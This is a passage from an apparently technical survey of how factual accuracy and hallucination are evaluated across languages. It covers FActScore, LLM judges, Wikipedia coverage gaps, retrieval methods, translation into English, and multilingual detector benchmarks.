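| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
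| GPT-3.5 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 59.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.3 | 56.4 | 43.8 |

No judge's scores were close to the human scores in all three languages. GPT-4 scored the texts too high, by almost 17 points in Bengali, and Gemini Pro scored them too low. GPT-3.5 came within two points of the human score in Bengali, but only because its mistakes largely cancelled out. It judged individual facts less accurately in Bengali than in Spanish.

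To find out why the judges disagreed with people, Vu and colleagues examined 180 disagreements for GPT-4 and 180 for Gemini. In 100 of the GPT-4 cases, the model had accepted a fact that other sources confirmed but the Wikipedia page lacked, apparently because it relied on information from its training. These cases made up 29 of the 60 GPT-4 disagreements in Spanish and 40 of the 60 in Bengali.

FActScore counts these verdicts as mistakes, but they brought GPT-4's score closer to the share of facts that were actually true. Native speakers who could search the whole internet found that 81.8% of Gemini's Bengali facts were true. GPT-4 gave a score of 74.0%, while people limited to Wikipedia gave 57.5%.

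Memory alone is less dependable. Without any Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 accepted 87.3% of Gemini's Arabic facts, while people searching the internet confirmed only 70.4%.

Gemini relied more on the passages, so incomplete passages hurt its accuracy more. In 65 of its 180 disagreements, the evidence was in a passage the retriever had missed or in a table that the program had dropped when converting the page to text. For example, Gemini rejected a correct statement about the tennis player Margaret Court's first major title because the page gave this only in a table. Keeping tables should help. In a fact-checking test by Shen and colleagues, removing tables and the summary boxes beside articles lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 66.2%.

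### Newer judges

All four judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on true and false statements in eight languages. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a structured database, and made false versions by swapping in other people, places or things. The models had to judge each statement from memory. The table shows results for the true statements and for one set of plausible false ones.

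| Model | True accepted, English | True accepted, Korean | False not rejected, English | False not rejected, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 88% | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 67% | 12% | 11% |

Llama had a strong tendency to answer "true" in Korean and Japanese, so it looks better in Korean than in English on a test that contains only true statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected false statements about equally well in English and Korean, although it may have had an advantage because it wrote the test sentences.

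Joshi and colleagues put Japanese in their top class for data, so a language's resources don't reliably predict how well a particular judge will work in it. Small open models like Llama are also the ones researchers with little money are most likely to use.

Larger models gave more encouraging results in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). Its author scored a Llama model's responses to 60 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian before seeing the scores from two judge models. GPT-4.1's scores correlated with the author's at 0.88, and DeepSeek's at 0.82. The judges' average scores were no further from the author's in Greek or Romanian than in English. But only one person scored the responses, there were only 15 claims per language, and all four languages are European.

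Judges have more trouble with African languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests them in ten of these languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. The judge reads a document and decides whether it supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information, so guessing would score about 33%. Most of the open models tested scored about that when given only instructions. The best open models reached about 60%.

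Three worked examples in the prompt raised the score of one of these models, AfriqueQwen-14B, from 34% to 77%, so it evidently understood much more of the text than its first score indicated. Pointing the models to the sentence containing the evidence often made little difference, and Azime and colleagues suggest that the models relied on memory instead. Further training made the evidence more useful. On health claims, a retrained AfriqueQwen scored 47% without the evidence sentence and 60% with it.

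Because a prompt can matter this much, a judge's results in one language don't reliably predict its results in another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which collected 1.07 million judge scores, recommends testing both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before use.

### Word overlap and entailment

Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, tested methods that are simpler than using a large language model as the judge and need no labelled hallucinations. They had an open model, BLOOMZ-mt, write biographies of 500 people in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

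One group of methods counts the words or names that a biography shares with the reference. The other uses entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A generated sentence gets the highest entailment probability that it has with any single sentence on the Wikipedia page:

entailment score = max over reference sentences of P(reference sentence implies generated sentence)

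Kang and colleagues then checked samples by hand in English and Chinese. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the share of facts that people found supported, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Method | All sentences | Sentences with one simple fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Shared names | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entailment | 0.49 | 0.35 |

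Word overlap did poorly because a false sentence can share most of its words with a true one. BLOOMZ-mt wrote that the footballer Alessandro Del Piero was born on September 28, 1976 in Brescia. The date was wrong and the page didn't give a birthplace, but a sentence like this can still score well because it shares names and common words with the page.

Entailment worked better on ordinary sentences than on single facts, which are what FActScore checks. Kang and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which entailment models failed on simple English sentences. The method also compares a fact with only one reference sentence at a time, so it can miss evidence that is indirect or spread across a page. For example, Wikipedia supported the claim that Del Piero was a forward only through a remark about the national coach's choice of players.

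Entailment was also poor at detecting facts that the page neither supports nor contradicts. Its correlation with human labels in these cases was 0.28 for ordinary sentences and 0.12 for single facts. This is a serious weakness because FActScore has to reject such facts.

The drop from 0.49 to 0.35 may also have other causes. The single facts were naturally short sentences, not the output of a splitter. About half of them were supported, while only about a tenth of the ordinary sentences were fully supported. Even in English, entailment does worse than models trained specifically to check facts, according to *MEMERAG* (2025).

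The other 17 languages had no human labels, but some of their automatic scores are clearly unusable. On average, 88% of the words in BLOOMZ-mt's English biographies also appeared in the reference, compared with 5% in Russian, 1% in Thai and 0% in Persian. BLOOMZ-mt rarely wrote a usable biography in Swedish, yet its score there was 86%. Almost all the near-zero scores were in languages with non-Latin scripts. Some common programs for counting shared words discard non-Latin letters, which would explain the pattern.

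Kang and colleagues also compared a model's answers with each other, which needs no reference text. In English, the resulting entailment scores had a correlation of 0.55 with those based on Wikipedia, but in Korean and Finnish the correlation was below 0.1. BLOOMZ-mt averaged only about two words or word parts per biography in these two languages, so the low correlations reflect that model more than the languages.

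### When the source is missing the facts

Even a perfect judge can't confirm a fact that the source doesn't contain. To measure the effect, Vu and colleagues had native speakers check the biographies of 32 people per language twice, first against one Wikipedia page in that language and then against the whole internet. The table shows the share of facts they found supported.

| | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
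|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro's biographies, one page | 75.3% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini Pro's biographies, internet | 82.9% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4's biographies, one page | 88.4% | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4's biographies, internet | 97.3% | 90.5% | 97.5% |

GPT-4's Spanish and Bengali biographies were equally accurate, at about 97%. The Bengali ones appear 27 points worse when checked against Wikipedia alone. People made all of these judgements, so a weak judge model can't explain the difference.

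Dividing each Wikipedia score by the internet score gives a rough measure of coverage, the share of true facts that the page contains. Coverage is about 91% in Spanish, 88% to 91% in Arabic, and 63% to 70% in Bengali. These figures come from small samples of different people in each language, so they may not represent each Wikipedia as a whole.

Letting labellers search every page of the same Wikipedia edition doesn't solve the problem. It raised the score for GPT-4's biographies by 5 points in Arabic but by less than half a point in Bengali, where most of the missing facts weren't on other pages either.

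English Wikipedia can fill some of these gaps. Vu and colleagues compared it with the local edition for well-known and little-known people, from regions where the language is spoken and from elsewhere. For Spanish and Arabic, the local edition was better for well-known local people, while English was better for little-known international ones. For Bengali, English Wikipedia was better for all four groups, but it still worked less well for local figures than for international ones. A test that includes only internationally famous people would miss this problem.

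FactNet shows how uneven Wikipedia is across many more languages. Shen and colleagues matched 1.7 billion Wikidata statements with 3 billion pieces of Wikipedia text. Five languages account for 63.4% of that text, while the 200 languages with the least text account for 2.7% combined. When a subject had a page, the researchers found matching text for 79% of the facts in high-resource languages but 36% in low-resource ones.

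Some of this gap comes from FactNet's matching method. It missed an estimated 17% of facts in the best-resourced group of languages and 36% in the least-resourced group, often because a page used unexpected wording or an unfamiliar template. The true difference in coverage is therefore probably smaller than the measured 79% versus 36%.

FactNet could still improve fact-checking because it gives each fact the same identifier in every language. If a Bengali page doesn't support a claim, a program could look up where the Spanish or English edition states the same fact. 61% of FactNet's facts are about subjects with pages in at least two languages, but only 32% have matching text in at least two. FactNet also can't help with facts that Wikidata lacks, which would include much of what is missing about local people.

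### Finding the right passage

Even when the source contains a fact, the retriever has to find it. Vu and colleagues translated facts and Wikipedia pages from the 2023 study into eight languages, so the content was the same in each. They compared two embedding models, which match texts by meaning, with the keyword method BM25. They measured recall as the share of the relevant text that was in the top five passages.

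| Retriever | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model (DistilUSE) | 67.7% | 66.1% | 64.7% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 51.2% |
| Embedding model (MiniLM) | 65.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 61.4% | 54.7% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 67.0% | 66.3% | 59.3% | 62.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% |

The embedding models scored much lower in Bengali than in English, while BM25 scored only about 5 points lower, probably because it needs no training data in the language. BM25's lowest score was in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

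Embedding models have improved since then, but keyword search remains competitive. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026) tested retrieval on Bengali farming advice. BM25, a keyword search method, put the right passage in its top ten for 50.6% of the questions, compared with 46.4% for a recent Gemini embedding model. Combining the two gave 53.9%.

When the question was in English and the passages were in Bengali, the keyword search method BM25 found only 0.4%, while the Gemini model found 42.5%. Keyword search is therefore a good choice within one language but useless for checking a Bengali claim against English Wikipedia, at least without translation.

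Retrieval also depended heavily on how a question was worded. The Gemini model found the right passage for 97% of formally worded safety questions but only 9.3% of questions in farmers' everyday language. Biographies and encyclopaedia pages are both fairly formal, so this problem is probably less serious for FActScore than it would be for checking a chatbot's answers to ordinary users.

In *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer* (2026), BM25 also beat four of five multilingual embedding models on Amharic, but models trained specifically on Amharic beat them all. On average across the ten African languages in AfrIFact, BM25 was better than six embedding models at finding the evidence sentence in documents on culture and news.

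More reference text can even make the results worse if the retriever ranks it badly. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) used a version of FActScore to check what GPT-5 and two smaller models wrote about rivers, natural disasters and cars in English and Chinese. It checked each text first against the subject's own Wikipedia page, then against that page plus extra pages from a Wikipedia search. The table shows the scores for GPT-5.

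| Subject and evidence | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers, own page | 55% | 38% |
| Rivers, with extra pages | 56% | 20% |
| Disasters, own page | 66% | 40% |
| Disasters, with extra pages | 63% | 18% |
| Cars, own page | 67% | 42% |
| Cars, with extra pages | 61% | 30% |

Adding more pages of evidence could make a supported fact look unsupported, because the judge was given only the five top-ranked paragraphs, and irrelevant ones from the extra pages could push out the one that supported it. This lowered the Chinese scores far more than the English ones, and Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the ranking was worse in Chinese.

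### How the errors combine

A simple formula shows how the source and the judge affect a score together. It extends the earlier formula for judge errors by including the source's coverage:

score = p·c·s + (1 − p·c)·u

- p is the share of the text's facts that are true.
- c is coverage, the share of those true facts that the source contains.
- s is the share of supported facts that the judge accepts, which falls if the retriever misses the evidence.
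- u is the share of unsupported facts that the judge accepts.

The values in the table are invented, but they are within a realistic range. In every row, 80% of the facts are true.

| Situation | c | s | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good source, good judge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Good source, weaker judge | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Poor source, good judge | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
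| Poor source, weaker judge | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the first row, p·c is 0.76, so the score is 0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.10, or about 0.75. In the last row, p·c is 0.48, so the score is 0.48 × 0.85 + 0.52 × 0.20, or about 0.51. The scores differ by about 24 points even though the two texts are equally true.

With these values, the poor source causes nearly all of the difference. When coverage is low, switching to the better judge barely changes the score, because the weaker judge's extra mistakes cancel each other out.

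The biographies GPT-4 wrote received FActScores of 72.8% in Spanish and 53.0% in Bengali when Gemini Pro checked them against Wikipedia, although about 97% of the facts were true in both languages.

Judges can also make text in a language look more accurate than it is. In the SWORD test, Llama 3.1 accepted 80% of true statements and 24% of false ones in English, and 88% and 70% in Korean. If it judged a text in which 80% of the claims were true, and did so from memory so that coverage played no part, it would score the text at about 69% in English and 85% in Korean.

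The formula doesn't account for splitting errors or mistakes in the source. It also uses the same value of u for unsupported facts that are false and those that are true but missing from the source. A judge like GPT-4 accepts more of the true ones because some were in its training data.

Low coverage also makes it harder to tell models apart. Each extra point of true facts raises the score by c × (s − u). The increase is about 0.81 of a point in the first row of the table and 0.39 in the last. If one model is 10 points more accurate than another, their scores differ by about 8 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

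The better model still scores higher, as long as coverage and the judge's error rates are the same for both models. This fits a further test by Vu and colleagues, in which two open judge models scored translated facts from the 2023 study. The subject models ranked in much the same order in each language, but their scores varied a lot between languages. Vu and colleagues conclude that FActScore can be used to compare models within one language, but not to compare a model's accuracy across languages.

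If researchers know c, s and u, they can work backwards to the true share:

p = (score − u) / (c × (s − u))

For the last row of the table, this gives (0.512 − 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.65), or 0.80. But measuring c, s and u requires human labels in the language, and the calculation magnifies small errors. If the measured score is off by 5 points, the estimate of p is off by about 6 points in the first row and 13 in the last.

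RiDiC roughly measures the errors that aren't caused by gaps in coverage. Braslavski and colleagues translated the 2023 facts and their supporting pages into Chinese, so the source contained the same information. Their program gave a score of 53.9%, while people gave 61.7%. The judge, the retriever and the translation together account for the difference of about 8 points.

GPT-5's texts about the best-known natural disasters scored 88% in English but 45% in Chinese. The Chinese pages may have contained less information, and the two languages had different judge models, both small and from 2024, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 got half its facts wrong in Chinese.

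### Three ways to give the judge more evidence

Vu and colleagues tried three remedies, all with Gemini Pro as the judge:

- **More passages:** the judge reads 20 passages from the Wikipedia page instead of 8.
- **Web search:** Gemini writes Google queries and judges the fact from the results.
- **Text from GPT-4:** GPT-4 turns the fact into a question and answers it from memory. The judge reads this answer together with the Wikipedia passages.

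The table shows how often the verdicts on Gemini's biographies matched those of people who could search the whole internet.

| Evidence | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages | 74.3% | 77.9% | 60.6% |
| 20 passages | 77.3% | 79.9% | 69.1% |
| Passages and text from GPT-4 | 84.6% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| Google Search | 83.2% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Native speaker with one Wikipedia page | 91.9% | 90.8% | 74.1% |

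Web search helped most in Bengali, where it raised accuracy by 26 points. With it, the judge was more accurate than native speakers who were limited to Wikipedia, which confirms that the source was the main problem. True facts that the judge rejected made up 38.8% of the total with 8 passages and 9.8% with web search.

In Arabic, web search improved accuracy by only 2.4 points. It halved the number of true facts the judge rejected, but the false facts the judge accepted rose from 4.4% to 11.5% of the total.

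Text from GPT-4 worked best in Spanish and Arabic, although nobody had checked it for errors. In Bengali it helped much less than web search, perhaps because GPT-4 had less information about the people involved.

Using a model's memory to check its own writing can let more false facts through. With Wikipedia passages alone, the judge accepted about three in ten of the false facts in GPT-4's Spanish biographies. It accepted about eight in ten once it also had text GPT-4 wrote from memory. Its overall accuracy still rose from 74.0% to 91.9%, because it rejected fewer true facts. Only about 3% of the facts were false, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 97.3%.

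### Translating into English

Another option is to translate the facts and the source into English first, as Multi-FAct did with biographies. Vu and colleagues tested this with Google Translate. The table shows each judge's accuracy on Gemini's Bengali biographies, again compared with people who could search the internet.

| Judge | In Bengali | Translated into English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
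| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 73.3% | +17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2% | 79.6% | +14.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 60.6% | 67.0% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4 | 86.0% | 84.0% | −2.0 |

In Bengali, translation helped the weaker judges most and slightly hurt GPT-4, which already handled the language well. In Spanish, it made little difference to GPT-3.5 or Mistral and lowered Gemini's accuracy from 74.3% to 69.0% on biographies Gemini had generated.

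Part of Gemini's gain in Bengali came from better retrieval. Vu and colleagues compared translating everything before the search with searching in Bengali and then translating the passages. This time they measured accuracy against human labels based on one Wikipedia page. Gemini's accuracy on its own biographies was 71.9% without translation, 79.5% with translation before the search, and 70.3% with translation afterwards. On GPT-4's biographies, translating before the search made almost no difference, and translating afterwards lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

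## Translating texts into English before scoring

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) translated biographies from German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali into English and scored them with the English FActScore program. They also scored English biographies for comparison.

### How Multi-FAct works

The program has four steps:

1. **Writing.** The subject model gets the prompt "Write a biography of", followed by a name, in the language being tested. GPT-4 translated this prompt, and native speakers checked it.
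2. **Translation.** GPT-3.5 translates the biography into English.
3. **Splitting.** Mistral 7B, a small open model, splits the English text into atomic facts.
4. **Judging.** Mistral compares each fact with passages from the person's English Wikipedia article. The fact must also pass the masking test from the original FActScore program.

Shafayat and colleagues give two main reasons for not checking each biography in its own language. The first is that Wikipedia editions differ in size and scope, so checking a Swahili biography against Swahili Wikipedia would apply a different standard from checking a German one against German Wikipedia. The second is that the retrieval and masking tools were built for English.

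The study also tried splitting French and Korean biographies into facts without translating them. Native speakers found the Korean facts reasonably good, but there was no masking model for either language, and the scores were less accurate without one. Splitting Korean also cost more, because language models break Korean text into more tokens than English text.

The lack of tools matters less now that more models can split text into claims and judge them in many languages. The argument for checking every text against a single source still holds, but doing so may not be fair to every language. English Wikipedia may cover most of the claims in a German biography but far fewer of those in a Swahili one.

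The choice of translator also affects the scores. Shafayat and colleagues rejected Google Translate because it sometimes changed a person's gender partway through a biography. In their test, the average absolute error in scores was 1.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 4.1 points with Google Translate. The largest error with Google Translate was 8.8 points, in Chinese.

### A test on texts that started in English

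To validate the method, Shafayat and colleagues took English biographies that people had already labelled for the 2023 FActScore study. GPT-4 translated them into the eight other languages, and Multi-FAct then translated them back and scored them. If translation preserves the facts, the scores should still match the human ones. In the table, a positive error means Multi-FAct's average score was too low.

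| Language | Correlation with human scores | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English, not translated | 0.84 | −1.4 |
| German | 0.83 | −0.7 |
| French | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | −1.4 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | −1.5 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | +2.1 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | +4.0 |
| Korean | 0.80 | +0.9 |
| Bengali | 0.84 | +2.7 |

Two translations lowered the correlation by at most 0.04, and the average error never exceeded 4 points. When Braslavski and colleagues instead ran FActScore in Chinese on translated data from the same study, the average was almost 8 points too low.

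Multi-FAct is better suited to comparing average scores than to judging a single text. Its errors on individual biographies had a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points in every language, including English.

The small average errors also depend on mistakes cancelling out. Across the eight translated languages, Mistral with retrieved passages scored the texts about 17 points too high, and the masking test alone about 12 points too high. Requiring a fact to pass both tests reduced the average error to 0.4 points. As with the original program, the mistakes may not cancel out for subject models more accurate than ChatGPT was, and Multi-FAct may score those models too low.

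A more basic limitation is that every text in the test was originally in English, so the names, job titles and institutions all had English forms already. A biography that a model writes directly in Bengali may use local terms with no settled translation, or sentences that are ambiguous or badly written. The test doesn't measure how well GPT-3.5 handles these problems.

It also can't show whether English Wikipedia contains the facts a model would include when writing in Bengali. For biographies written directly in Arabic and Bengali, Vu and colleagues found that translation made Mistral's verdicts more accurate but its overall scores too high.

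### Using translated Wikipedia articles as the source

Many people have no English Wikipedia article, so Shafayat and colleagues tested whether articles from other language editions could replace the English one. They used GPT-3.5 to translate articles about 157 people from the 2023 study and checked the labelled biographies against the translations. Errors were fairly low with French, Spanish and German articles and higher with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones.

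Much of the difference came from article length. The error fell roughly linearly as the articles got longer, presumably because longer articles contain more of the facts to be checked.

Combining articles from several languages also helped. The combined Asian-language articles gave an error of about 20 points, lower than any one of those languages alone. Combining the European-language articles, or all eight non-English editions, brought the error close to zero. This method doesn't resolve contradictions between articles, which Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge can happen on controversial subjects.

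The test favours articles that resemble the English one because people had labelled the biographies using English Wikipedia. If a Korean article confirmed a true fact that the English article lacked, the program's correct verdict would count as a mistake. An error near zero means that the combined articles gave about the same score as English Wikipedia, but that score could still be inaccurate.

In a second test, Shafayat and colleagues took 10,000 people from each language's Wikipedia and, of those who also had an English article, kept the 100 with the longest articles in that language. Longer articles again worked better, but even the selected articles were much shorter than the English ones. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words after translation, compared with 5,003 for the English articles about the same people. For Bengali, the averages were 2,772 and 5,830 words.

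### People whom English Wikipedia leaves out

Translation doesn't help when the reference source is missing or incomplete. Suppose a model writes 20 facts about the mayor of a small town in Bangladesh, and 18 of them are true. If the mayor has no English Wikipedia article, Multi-FAct has nothing to check the facts against. If a short Bengali article confirms five of the facts, translating that article would give the biography a score of 25%, although 90% of its facts are true. Joining articles wouldn't raise the score if this is the only one about the mayor.

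Even when an English article exists, it may contain little. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 300 English Wikipedia biographies of women with French, Chinese or Azerbaijani articles about the same women. The English articles fully covered only 13.9% of the claims in the other articles. Another 26.2% of the claims added detail to something in the English article, 11.4% appeared to conflict with it, and 48.6% had no counterpart in it.

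Even with a perfect judge, an exact translation of the fuller articles would therefore get a FActScore of about 14% when checked against the English ones. This case is extreme because the researchers deliberately chose women whose non-English articles were longer. But it shows that English Wikipedia isn't always the most complete source, and that it can be a poor one for women who are well known outside the English-speaking world.

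### National leaders in nine languages

For their main experiment, Shafayat and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing people who were likely to be well documented. They asked GPT-4 for biographies of the 2015 leaders of 80 countries, 20 in each of four regions. The table shows the average FActScore for each group. "America" includes North and South America, Australia and New Zealand.

| Language of the biography | Africa | America | Asia | Europe | All leaders |
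|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| German | 62.2% | 64.2% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| Swahili | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| English | 60.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| French | 59.5% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| Bengali | 57.9% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Arabic | 49.3% | 55.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| Korean | 48.1% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
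| Chinese | 45.3% | 50.2% | 47.9% | 51.4% | 48.7% |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that English was consistently ahead in both accuracy and the number of facts, but Spanish, German and Swahili all scored higher than English on accuracy. The top five languages are within two points of one another, too close to rank given the size of the errors in the validation test.

Swahili also scored high with models other than GPT-4. It had the highest score of the nine languages with GPT-4o, at 65%, and tied with French for the highest with GPT-3.5, at 59%. Claude 3 Opus scored lower in Swahili (62%) than in English (70%).

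Brevity may be the explanation, since shorter texts tend to get higher FActScores. GPT-4's English biographies contained more correct facts than those in any other language, even where the scores were similar, so Shafayat and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of correct facts.

The low scores for Chinese and Korean are harder to dismiss because they are nearly 13 points below English, much more than the 4-point error for Chinese in the validation test. They also varied more than twice as much from leader to leader as the English scores. Some biographies may have failed almost completely, for example because GPT-4 didn't recognise a name in Chinese or Korean script, or because GPT-3.5 translated the name back as someone else's.

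GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 in some languages. In Bengali, it scored 58%, compared with 12% for GPT-3.5. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are in any of the nine languages.

The evidence for differences between regions is weaker. In six of the nine languages, biographies of American leaders had the highest average score, and in most languages the 20 best-scoring biographies were mainly of American and European leaders. Shafayat and colleagues see this as a Western bias in GPT-4. But in English the regions differ by only 2.5 points, and with 20 leaders per region, chance could easily produce a gap that size. English Wikipedia may also have more detail on Western leaders, which would raise their scores even if GPT-4 were equally accurate about everyone.

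### Scoring with and without translation

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, scored the same kind of text with and without translating it into English first. They asked six open models, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families, for biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. Each person had a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages, which favoured internationally famous people, especially Americans.

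In one setup, GPT-4 translated each biography into English, and Mistral compared it with the summary of the person's English Wikipedia page. In the other, Mistral compared the untranslated biography with the summary in the same language. Chataigner and colleagues grouped the languages by how much web text each had. The low-resource group was Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese.

| Languages | All six models, translated | All six models, original | Llama 70B, translated | Llama 70B, original | Aya 35B, translated | Aya 35B, original |
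|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 58.5% | 68.6% | 56.0% | 74.4% | 65.0% |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 47.8% | 68.1% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 49.5% |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 44.4% | 67.4% | 49.8% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

Llama 70B's biographies in low-resource languages scored 17 points below its English ones when evaluated in the original languages, but slightly above them after translation into English. The 17-point gap therefore probably comes mostly from the judge and the local Wikipedia pages.

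Aya 35B, by contrast, scored higher without translation. Its biographies in the five low-resource languages, none of which it officially supports, scored 38.0% in the original languages and 28.3% after translation into English. A weak judge may have accepted false facts in the original languages that the English check rejected.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of translation, because the two setups differ in both language and source. The original-language setup also included some English. Chataigner and colleagues noticed that Mistral often translated facts into English without being asked when it split a text. It then had to compare an English fact with, say, a Tamil passage.

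Translation may also remove content. For English biographies, the two setups used the same prompts and source, but the program found an average of 103 facts per text without the translation step and 82 with it. Perhaps GPT-4 shortened some English texts when asked to translate them into English.

Chataigner and colleagues also tested the judge by checking English Wikipedia summaries against themselves. These should score 100%, but they typically scored between 90% and 100%. A perfect biography could therefore lose up to about 10 points even in English, where Mistral is probably at its best. Wikipedia summaries from other languages scored much lower when translated and checked against the English ones, but people wrote those summaries, so many of the rejected facts may well be true.

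After translation, English biographies averaged 82 facts, of which 71.8%, or roughly 59, were supported. Those in low-resource languages averaged 34 facts, of which 47.6%, or about 16, were supported. The gap is again larger in supported facts than in scores, since the English biographies scored one and a half times as high but contained more than three times as many supported facts.

The low-resource scores are also less stable. When Chataigner and colleagues changed the wording of the request, scores for the same person had a standard deviation of 10.2 points in low-resource languages, twice that in English. They also had few usable texts in Malay and Javanese, because the models usually answered in another language.

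### When translation is worth it

In Bengali, translation helped the weaker judges most, and the same pattern appears in Greek and Romanian. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, two small models judged claims from fact-checking websites, first in Greek or Romanian and then in English translation.

| Judge | Greek | Greek, translated | Romanian | Romanian, translated | English claims |
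|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 64.2% | 17.9% | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8% | 51.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 58.4% |

Llama gained far more than Qwen, which was already better at both languages. Unlike the biographies in Multi-FAct's validation test, these claims didn't start out in English. But most of them were false, so accuracy mainly reflects how readily a model rejects claims, and some of Llama's gain may come from rejecting them more readily in English. The English claims were also different from the translated ones, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily due to translation.

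When the judge reads the language well, the main reason to translate is to use English sources, which doesn't require translating the whole text first. Song, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read each sentence in its original language and write its claims directly in English. They compared the results with claims written by people, using an F1 score that counts partial matches. The best of their five prompts scored 75.2 on English sentences, 78.1 on French, 71.1 on Chinese and 70.5 on Azerbaijani.

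Azerbaijani scored less than five points below English, while the choice of prompt made a much larger difference. The version based on FActScore's own prompt scored 52.9 in English and 54.0 in Azerbaijani. Evaluators could check English claims produced this way against English Wikipedia, a translated local article, or both. This would keep the common standard that Shafayat and colleagues wanted without discarding information found only in the local article.

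## How well detectors work in low-resource languages

FActScore and its successors compare a text with a source, but many detectors work without one. Some have a language model judge a statement from memory, some compare several answers to the same question, and some read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Two tests of such detectors found very different drops outside English, though much of the difference arises because the tests used different metrics and tasks. In one, a small model judging statements from memory scored 21 points lower in Sepedi, a South African language, than in English. In the other, a classifier trained on models' internal states scored 5 points lower in Bengali than in English.

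### Four test sets

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in 14 languages, is the broadest of the newer test sets. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) covers four South African languages, *BenHalluEval* (2026) covers Bengali, and *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers Arabic, Hindi and Turkish as well as English.

| Test set | Where the errors come from | What the detector has to do |
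|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | Models' own answers | Mark the hallucinated words |
| Multi-Hall-SA | A model changed one detail in a true statement | Call a statement true or hallucinated |
| BenHalluEval | A model wrote false answers, summaries and solutions | Call a text correct or hallucinated |
| Halluverse-M3 | A model made one change to a correct text | Compare both versions and name the type of error |

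Only Mu-SHROOM uses errors that models made without being asked to make them. People marked the hallucinated words in its test data, and the contestants' programs tried to mark the same words. One of the scores was intersection over union (IoU), the amount of text that both the program and the people marked divided by the amount that either marked. If people mark "exceeded analyst expectations" and a program marks only "exceeded", the IoU is 1/3 when counted in words, even though the program found the error. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports a high ranking with an average IoU of 0.53.

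Some teams imitated a panel of human labellers. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model mark suspect words and three others vote on them. Their program came first in Arabic and Basque, and second in German, Swedish and Finnish. These rankings compare teams within a language, so first place in Basque doesn't mean the program worked as well there as in German. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar method, in which several models play different roles, and reports a small test in which giving the models relevant knowledge proved important. Not every team worked on every language, and Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, studied only English.

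### South African languages

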